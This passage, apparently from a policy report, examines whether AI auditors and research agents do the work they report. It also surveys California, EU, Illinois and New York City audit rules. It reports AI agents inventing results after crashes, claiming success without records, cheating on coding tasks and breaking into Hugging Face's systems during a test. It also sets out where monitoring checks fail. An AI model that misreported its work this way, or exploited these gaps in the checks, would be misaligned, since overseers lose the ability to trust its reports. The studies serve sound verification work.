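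AI systems also leave work undone. They earn no fee, but their training may have rewarded reports that look complete. An AI system may report a check it never made, or repeat another system's findings without verifying them. The person who signs the certificate may not know anything is missing.

### Repeating an alarm

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether a model that audits other AI agents checks their reports or just passes them on. Six agents handled an order in turn, from certifying the raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop, and each filed a report. In some runs one company owned all six steps, and in others three or six companies shared them. In half the cases, Arslan introduced one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The other half were matching cases with no defect.

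Another model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as the auditor and had to identify where any defect had entered. It could read the initial paperwork and the six reports, but not the later records the agents had worked from. Each report stated whether the agent had raised an alarm, what kind of problem it had seen, which step it suspected and why. The auditor's prompt was neutral, stating that a defect might or might not exist and that reporting none could be correct.

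| Model playing the agents | Type of case | Auditor blamed someone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defect | 40.4% of 3,999 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No defect, but an agent raised an alarm | 62.6% of 281 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Defect | 40.5% of 4,000 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No defect, but an agent raised an alarm | 34.4% of 2,868 |
| Both | No defect and no alarm | None of 7,996 |

With the Claude agents, the auditor blamed someone more often after a false alarm than when there was a real defect, but with the GPT agents it did so less often. The 62.6% figure comes from only 281 cases, because the Claude agents seldom raised false alarms. The comparison is also uneven because all 281 cases contained an alarm, whereas Arslan drew the defective cases at random, and in some of those no agent may have raised one.

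Comparing the two kinds of clean case gives better evidence that the auditor was relaying the agents' claims. Neither kind contains a defect, so an auditor that checked the facts would clear both. This auditor blamed nobody when the agents were silent, but blamed an innocent party in a third to nearly two-thirds of cases with a false alarm. It rejected many false alarms, so it was not simply copying, but it had little evidence of its own to weigh against an agent's claim.

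An earlier version of the prompt wrongly told the auditor that someone had introduced a defect. The auditor accepted this claim in 62.3% of the silent clean cases with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. A developer that could write an AI auditor's instructions might therefore change the auditor's verdict without changing the evidence.

### Hiding the suggested answer

In a separate part of the study, which used only defective cases, Arslan examined those where none of the agents had suspected the right step. With the GPT agents, the auditor found the right step only 4.1% of the time, although a random guess among the five possible steps would succeed 20% of the time. The same auditor succeeded 60.3% of the time when given the original documents from the same cases, so the reports had misled it.

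Arslan then edited each report, deleting only the clause that named the suspected step. The table shows how often each auditor found the right step when the agents had suggested only wrong ones.

| Auditor | Model playing the agents | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
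| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Stronger auditors were not reliably more independent. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Qwen3-30B, but GPT-5 gained less from the deletion than Qwen3-30B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 38 points with the GPT agents and 26 with the Claude agents. These replications tested only the deleted clause, so the 62.6% result still depends on a single auditor.

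Deleting the clause also removed good suggestions. When a GPT agent had named the right step, deletion lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, deletion helps overall only if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. In a second simulation, about companies that build and test software, deletion helped more and did no clear harm.

These results all come from simulations, and the deletion test was exploratory. Arslan set out to test whether agents that share responsibility raise fewer alarms as the chain gets longer, and found no support for that. Still, the remedy is easy to try in an audit. A verifier could give its AI system the transcripts first, and withhold the developer's conclusion and the original auditor's score until the system has submitted its own.

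### Results without a run

AI agents with full access to the records can still report work they did not do. The best evidence comes from agents that do research, which is similar to evaluation because the agent runs code, collects scores and writes a report.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks and had the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on invented or placeholder data. The often-quoted figure of 80% therefore describes only ten tasks and one agent. In the logs, the agent tended to invent results after its code had crashed or a missing component had stopped it, even when instructed not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers caught some of the inventions because the numbers were implausible, and an AI judge that could also read the code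 and logs caught more.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks and asked it to criticise its own work. Claude reported success on all eight, but none of the claims had a record that Chen could verify. Logging was optional in this version of the experiment, so the agent may have done the work without recording it, like an auditor who kept no workpapers. Chen ran each task only once.

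Two studies from 2026 found less outright invention. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

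*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written reports with the code behind them. Of 188 projects from one automated research system, 96 had enough material to audit, and 28 of those contained at least one mismatch. In ten cases the code used a different method from the one described, and in seven it let test data leak into training. Only one project had a result typed directly into the code, and none used an invented dataset.

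In eight of the 96 projects, re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers even though the code did not match the report. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if the report said that the model had 2 million tokens per task but the script allowed only 200,000. A verifier who only re-ran the script would get the same low score and might clear the auditor.

The 2025 experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. The later studies used newer models but also different tasks and ways of checking, so the results do not show that newer models are more honest. The low pass rate in the 2026 benchmark suggests that unreliable reporting remains common, even if the reported numbers now more often come from a real run.

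### Accepting no claim without a record

Chen's remedy, EviBound, requires an agent to support each claim with evidence. Before the run, the agent must list what will show success, including a run identifier, the measurements it will take and the files it will produce. Three AI agents review this list and can reject it. After the run, an ordinary program looks up the identifier in a log, confirms that the run finished and checks that the files exist. A claim that fails any of these tests stays out of the report.

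With both steps, Chen verified seven of the eight tasks, and the system blocked the other because its list contained placeholders. The whole set took 26 minutes instead of 24. Chen also tried the later check without the earlier review. Two claims failed, and the check blocked both, so the review seems mainly to have prevented wasted runs.

A record of a finished run does not show that a number in the report came from that run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only searches an agent's files for a reported number would accept 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. They wrote a stricter program that uses the words around a number to identify the result it should match. It certified 85 numbers, and human readers agreed with 78 of them. But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is a reason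 to look further. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the genuine matches but accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers.

Such checks need records that most AI research systems do not supply. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. An audit contract could require both logs and seeds. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

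### Running the check somewhere else

A fresh environment guards against leftover files, hidden settings and results the first agent prepared in advance. ReAgent, an auditing system built by Shen and colleagues, first compares each claim with the code and then runs the code in an isolated environment. It may repair a file path or install missing software but may not change the method. If a missing file stops the run, ReAgent reports the check as blocked rather than calling the claim false.

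The table compares how well ReAgent and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, spotted mismatches between reports and code. Both systems used GPT-5.4. The figures are numbers of projects, converted from the percentages that Shen and colleagues published.

| Auditing system | Mismatches found (of 28) | Sound projects wrongly flagged (of 68) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78% |
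| Codex | 19 | 47 | 42% |
| Calling every project sound | 0 | 0 | 71% |

The large gap between ReAgent and Codex must come from the procedure, since the model was the same. But an auditor that approved everything would have been right more often than Codex and nearly as often as ReAgent. A verifier therefore has to look at missed problems and false alarms separately, as with human auditors.

Shen and colleagues excluded 79 of the original 188 projects because they could not re-run them without a missing dataset or model file. A verifier of a safety audit may face the same obstacle when a developer has withdrawn the model version that the auditor tested.

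### Planting errors for an AI auditor to find

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors by planting errors in research reports. The researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor could search a full record of the research, including the code, the logs and a saved copy of each stage.

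With that record, an auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.965. F1 combines the share of false claims the auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect. With only the report, the auditor scored 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims without reading them. A capable model is therefore of little use as an auditor if it sees only the finished report. METR had caught the same model cheating on coding tasks, so a high score at finding false claims does not mean a model's own work is trustworthy.

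Auditors also did worse when the evidence was scattered, as it was in the records of two other research systems. One altered report left out a warning that the researchers had used the same data both to choose a model and to test it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence for it was in the files.

In a small trial, eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four with an AI auditor found 3.5 errors on average, while the four with only the paper and its code found 0.25. An AI auditor also found a real fault in the system that Queen and colleagues had built. During an earlier project, the system had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. The researchers returned to a stage saved before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later stages.

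The planted errors all contradicted the record, so the benchmark measures how well an auditor compares a report with its record and would not reveal a record that was false from the start. But planting errors costs far less when the auditor is software. A separate test of a human audit firm would cost $400,000 or more by the earlier figures, whereas a verifier could slip a few altered transcripts into every batch that an AI auditor reads. The verifier would have to change the alterations regularly, because future models may learn the old ones in training.

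### Training a solver and an auditor together

A developer can also try to train an AI auditor to look harder. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass.

Their theory resembles the inspection game. Suppose the auditor gains R for catching a bad answer, pays a cost k for each audit and loses F for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is

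(R − k) ÷ (R + F).

As in the inspection game, a larger penalty for the solver only leads to fewer checks. But a larger reward for the auditor's catches increases the share of good answers. If k is 0.1 and F is 0.5, raising that reward, R, from 1 to 3 increases the share from 60% to 83%.

The theory also suggests that no fixed set of rewards will keep the pair at the best outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. A controller chose one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and scored the pair on separate problems. A correct program that the auditor passed scored 1, a bug it caught 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected bug −1. The controller then used the better-scoring tables more often.

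The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 coding model. Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses, including those in which it declined to answer. With fixed rewards, the share stayed at around 60%. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for part of the difference.

On 400 new problems, the solver was wrong 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined to answer so often that the pair scored lower on the researchers' scale than the original model. An AI auditor with the same habit would return many verdicts of "could not determine". These are safer than false clearances, but people would have to resolve those cases themselves.

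This is also unusually easy to try in coding, because Agarwal and colleagues could run each program against tests with known results. Most safety evaluations have no known results to check against, so a developer would have to train the auditor on planted flaws, and the auditor might learn to find little besides those.

### Cheaper checks and shared blind spots

The strongest argument for AI auditors is that they could make re-checks much cheaper. Random re-checks cost an average of $27,000 per audit in the earlier example. If AI cut the cost of each re-check from $100,000 to $10,000, the verifier could re-check every audit and still spend less. But AI also makes cheating cheaper, since a model can write 3,000 plausible fake transcripts for very little money, so logs that the developer has also signed would become more important.

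The main danger is that the auditor and the verifier may overlook the same things. Human audit firms can share blind spots too, but two copies of the same model may share nearly all of theirs, so repeating the check would not help much. Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but Arslan warns that separately developed models can share biases.

Shared blind spots matter most when the task calls for judgement, such as deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. They matter much less when checking whether the auditor did the work, because an ordinary program, which has none of a language model's weaknesses, can count the transcripts, match them to the server logs and confirm the model version. People could then read a random sample of the answers, including some on which both AI systems agreed.

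The choice of model can also change the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, which used a different model and different software, re-grade 30 of the research papers, and it passed twice as many as the first. A developer that could choose the judge after seeing both sets of results would pick the more lenient one. The verifier should choose the model and its instructions before the evaluation begins, and avoid using the developer's own model to judge the developer's work.

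An AI system also cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. The firm that signs the certificate has to bear the full penalty for checks that its software reported but never ran. Otherwise, the firm will have little reason to find out whether the software ran them.

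## What present rules and agreements check

A firm that certifies work it did not do will face consequences only if a law, contract or licence imposes them. Most of the rules that could penalize AI auditors for this are less than two years old. How well they guard against unperformed audits depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what records the rules require, whether anyone re-checks the work, and what the penalty is for a false certificate.

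The table gives the answers for two California laws, the European Union's rules for the largest AI models, and New York City's older law on hiring software. The answers for the California laws come from the enacted texts, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduce.

| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Records | Re-checks | Cost of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
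| California, AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | The auditor keeps reports and supporting documents for ten years | Only after a complaint, if the state decides to investigate | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, at market rates that may not depend on the result | The auditor must keep "adequate documentation" | None on a schedule | Suspension or loss of the state's designation |
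| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | No rule | The developer keeps documentation for ten years | The EU's AI Office may test the model itself | No penalty for the auditor, but the developer risks a fine |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or the software's seller | No rule | The employer publishes a summary of the results | The city may inspect employers | No penalty for the auditor, but the employer risks a fine |

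In every row the client can choose its own auditor, and no row includes random re-checks of auditors' work.

### California's registry

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed nine days later, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the registry by 1 December 2027 but does not bring forward the 2029 registration deadline.

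The law is strongest on records. Under AB 1405, the hypothetical auditor that asks 30 biology questions instead of 300 would have to report the scope of the audit and anything within that scope that it did not assess. The report would also have to include the supporting documents and a signed, dated statement that the audit complied with the law. The auditor would have to keep all this for ten years, so it could not plausibly claim to have thrown away the missing transcripts. It could still forge them, as BF Borgers forged its workpapers.

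However, few people will see those records. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the law does not require that the state or the public receive a copy. The registry will publish the auditor's name, certifications and standard procedures, with trade secrets redacted, but it will not publish audit results.

The agency may investigate when it receives a report that an auditor has broken the law, so someone has to notice the violation and report it. That person is most likely to be an employee of the auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors from stopping employees from reporting violations or punishing them for doing so. This protection might have helped at BF Borgers, where staff did the copying, but it wouldn't help when an auditor works alone.

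Under the earlier figures, an auditor gains $600,000 by skipping the work and stands to lose $3 million, so a system that relies on complaints would deter it only if at least one empty audit in five led to the full loss. Nobody knows how often employees would come forward, and the size of the loss is also uncertain. The law sets no fine, although the Attorney General might seek one under other laws. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give it a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the problem. If running the missing tests late counts as a cure, a first offence might cost the auditor little more than the work it had tried to avoid.

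The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles any investigation. Similar standards did not prevent misconduct at the audit firm BF Borgers.

The independence rules block some obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, and a firm may not assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. But the law states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator could start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

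The registry may not cover some safety evaluations. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio's test of what GPT-6.2 Astra knows about viruses measures the model itself, so it probably falls outside that definition unless a state law comes to depend on the result. A draft described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted definition omits them.

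Running the registry may cost more than re-checking the most important audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If auditors did 20 frontier audits a year at the costs used earlier, re-checking 27% of them would cost about $540,000, roughly a tenth of the lower estimate.

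### California's voluntary certificate

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405, although some commentary written before 9 September describes it as a failed bill. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, confirms that it takes effect on 1 January. SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditor, the IVO, which the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The executive order moved the deadline for publishing the application rules and criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

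The enacted law is much weaker than the scheme that Freedman and others proposed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the changes. In an early version, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A later version replaced the Attorney General with a state commission that would write audit standards. Legislators dropped both the presumption and the commission.

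What remains is optional, so no developer needs an IVO to build or release a model. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls that phrase unclear, but suggests that a court might treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour.

With the presumption replaced by weaker wording, a certificate gives developers less protection in court. They therefore have less reason to buy an empty one, but also less reason to pay for a proper audit. A lawsuit could also act as a check, because the claimant's lawyers would want to show that the auditor had not done the work and could demand its records. But that check comes only after the harm, which is too late for the worst risks.

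An IVO may charge the developer market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. This bans the most direct form of bribery but doesn't remove the IVO's other incentives to please the developer or skip work.

When the agency decides whether to suspend an IVO, it must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity. An unperformed audit would fit several of these grounds, but the law sets no schedule for the agency to check for such problems. Each IVO must file an annual report on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but it could complete most of that report truthfully even if it had run no tests that year.

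The agency must also avoid duplicate paperwork where practicable, including by accepting audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. Mondaq's summary lists SOC 2 among the frameworks that might qualify. DeepDelver's allegations about SOC 2 reports remain unproven, but they show why the agency should ask for the records behind an audit done elsewhere before relying on it.

### What California's experts recommended in November

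Newsom's order also asked the agency to consult national experts on stronger rules, with a deadline of 16 November. The questions included whether to place IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments these companies must already file.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. The experts were Hadfield, whose proposal for private regulators came up earlier, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. They recommended that the state set baseline standards and that developers be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

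CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two recommendations that would affect auditors' incentives. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hired their own. Assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, but that package also included re-checks and central payment of auditors.

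Regulators would also see more than they do under the September laws. IVOs would have to give them unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. This would stop a developer from hiding a bad result, and an official could compare the findings with those for similar models. To detect an invented result, the official would also need the transcripts and server logs.

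One recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, rather than on auditing. In the earlier example, random re-checks cost $27,000 for each $400,000 audit, so a surcharge of about 7% would pay for them. A percentage surcharge also adds more to the price of thorough audits than cheap ones, which is counterproductive if the state wants developers to pay for more testing.

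None of this is binding. Legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Illinois and Washington

Illinois lawmakers went further than California on audits. Their SB 315 is the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Because the audits are mandatory, a developer with something to hide cannot decline one.

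In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O’Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says he and his colleagues concluded that organisations assessed to meet a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Both could be right. A developer will do the minimum the law enforces, so the result depends on whether anyone inspects the work.

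Congress has not yet passed a comparable requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would write testing requirements into federal law, and Representative Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote on it. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would introduce third-party audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its final wording, it could replace the Illinois requirement before anyone learned whether that requirement worked.

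Federal arrangements are currently voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no compulsory licensing. The White House accord, in which six companies promised outside audits, is also voluntary, so a company could legally break its promise by hiring a lenient auditor or none at all.

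A federal testing centre could in principle re-check private auditors. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's present centre as an unlikely candidate. It has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget) and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A verifier under political pressure could overlook bad audits of favoured companies, and outsiders could not notice this if it published nothing.

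### The European Union

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the code commits developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own testing.

A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal because the field is so small, but it at least gives developers an honest alternative to hiring someone who will sign without doing the work.

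The penalties are far larger than California's, but they fall on the developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for answering its requests with misleading information. These fines give a developer a reason to check that its auditor did the work, provided it expects the Commission to find out if the auditor didn't.

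The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, in some circumstances, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Such testing effectively re-checks the auditor's conclusion. But the office uses this power when investigating a developer, and auditors cannot expect re-checks at any fixed rate.

### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have written their own rules to describe how much a reader should trust an audit. The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, run from 1 to 4. A level 1 audit covers particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. The upper levels aim to withstand deception by the company and move towards continuous verification.

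These levels describe how well an audit resists a dishonest developer. A dishonest auditor could label an audit "level 2" without doing the work. The label would still help a verifier, because it implies specific steps, such as interviewing staff and getting access to internal documents, that should have left traces. A verifier could ask the developer whether the auditor ever requested those interviews or that access.

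AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness in the relationship between evaluator and developer, so that readers can tell whether the developer controlled the outcome. Its guidance on testing time let readers see how short SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra was.

Evaluators decide whether they have met AEF-1, so a dishonest one can falsely claim to comply and risk mainly its reputation. The standard still helps an honest evaluator object when a developer offers too little time or asks for too much control. California could make the standard more useful by adopting parts of it, since AB 1405 lets the agency add professional standards that registered auditors must follow.

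### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its staff and systems, as in Anthropic's agreement with Accenture and OpenAI's November programme. They can see things that an outside evaluator with only a login and four days cannot. Their requests and test runs also leave records on the developer's systems, so an evaluator that did nothing for a month would have difficulty hiding it from the developer.

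The auditor could hide this from everyone else if the developer didn't mind. The developer holds the records, controls access and can end the arrangement. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help businesses use Anthropic's models. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not conduct a covered audit if a business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The agency may have to decide whether a partnership of this kind would fail that test.

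Smaller evaluators depend on developers mainly for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, though pooled funding would not by itself guarantee access.

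Control over what evaluators publish was still in dispute in October 2026. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators urged developers to rely on evaluators with full editorial control. OpenAI, by contrast, can redact its assessors' reports. The signatories also wanted developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff.

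Redaction can also help an auditor hide skipped work, because readers can't tell a passage the developer removed from one the auditor never wrote. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring an IVO that redacts its annual report to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. Applying the same rule to audit reports would let a verifier check whether the redacted passages ever existed.

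The developer's employees are another source of evidence, since they know whether the evaluators ran the tests and which model the evaluators received. OpenAI has dismissed staff who say they were dismissed over their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denies. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to an assessor. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers at audit firms but not at developers. California has separate protections for employees of AI companies, and the November recommendations would extend these to contractors and former employees.

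### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even after such a serious incident, the three researchers who carried out the outside review had six days to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents had done. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, and METR received no payment.

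Working without pay removes the fee as a motive for pleasing the developer, but the motive Saurous described remains, because METR will want access to OpenAI's next model too. An unpaid evaluator also bears the cost of every extra day, so it has a reason to keep the work short even when everyone is honest.

The agreed questions kept the review narrow, and a fault outside them could have gone unexamined. But a published list of questions, with the number of people and days, lets readers see how much work was done. Three people working for six days is 18 person-days, which is a small review, so readers would have reason to doubt an auditor who later claimed to have reconstructed the entire incident in that time. The review was an honest report on limited work. A verifier with access to the same logs could repeat parts of it, but the review's terms did not provide for one.

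### New York City's re-check

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when a government has to enforce a requirement to audit software. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias within the year before it is used, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation.

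In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

The staff were checking the city, not the auditors, so their findings do not show that anyone faked a bias audit. They were also looking for comparatively simple problems, such as an employer failing to publish what the law requires. Missing transcripts in a safety evaluation would be much harder to spot than a missing page on a website. Some of the potential violations might also turn out, on closer inspection, not to be violations.

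The city also relied heavily on complaints, and it received very few. Job applicants seldom know that software has screened them, let alone whether an auditor tested it. Applicants who wanted to complain might not have reached the right office, since the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools. California's registry will also rely on complaints, and the public will know even less about an AI laboratory's audits than applicants know about an employer's software.

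If all 17 violations were real, the city's inspectors caught about 6% of them. A verifier that caught empty audits at the same rate could re-check every audit and still fail to deter empty ones. In the earlier example, an auditor that skipped the work would gain $600,000 and face an expected loss of about $176,000.
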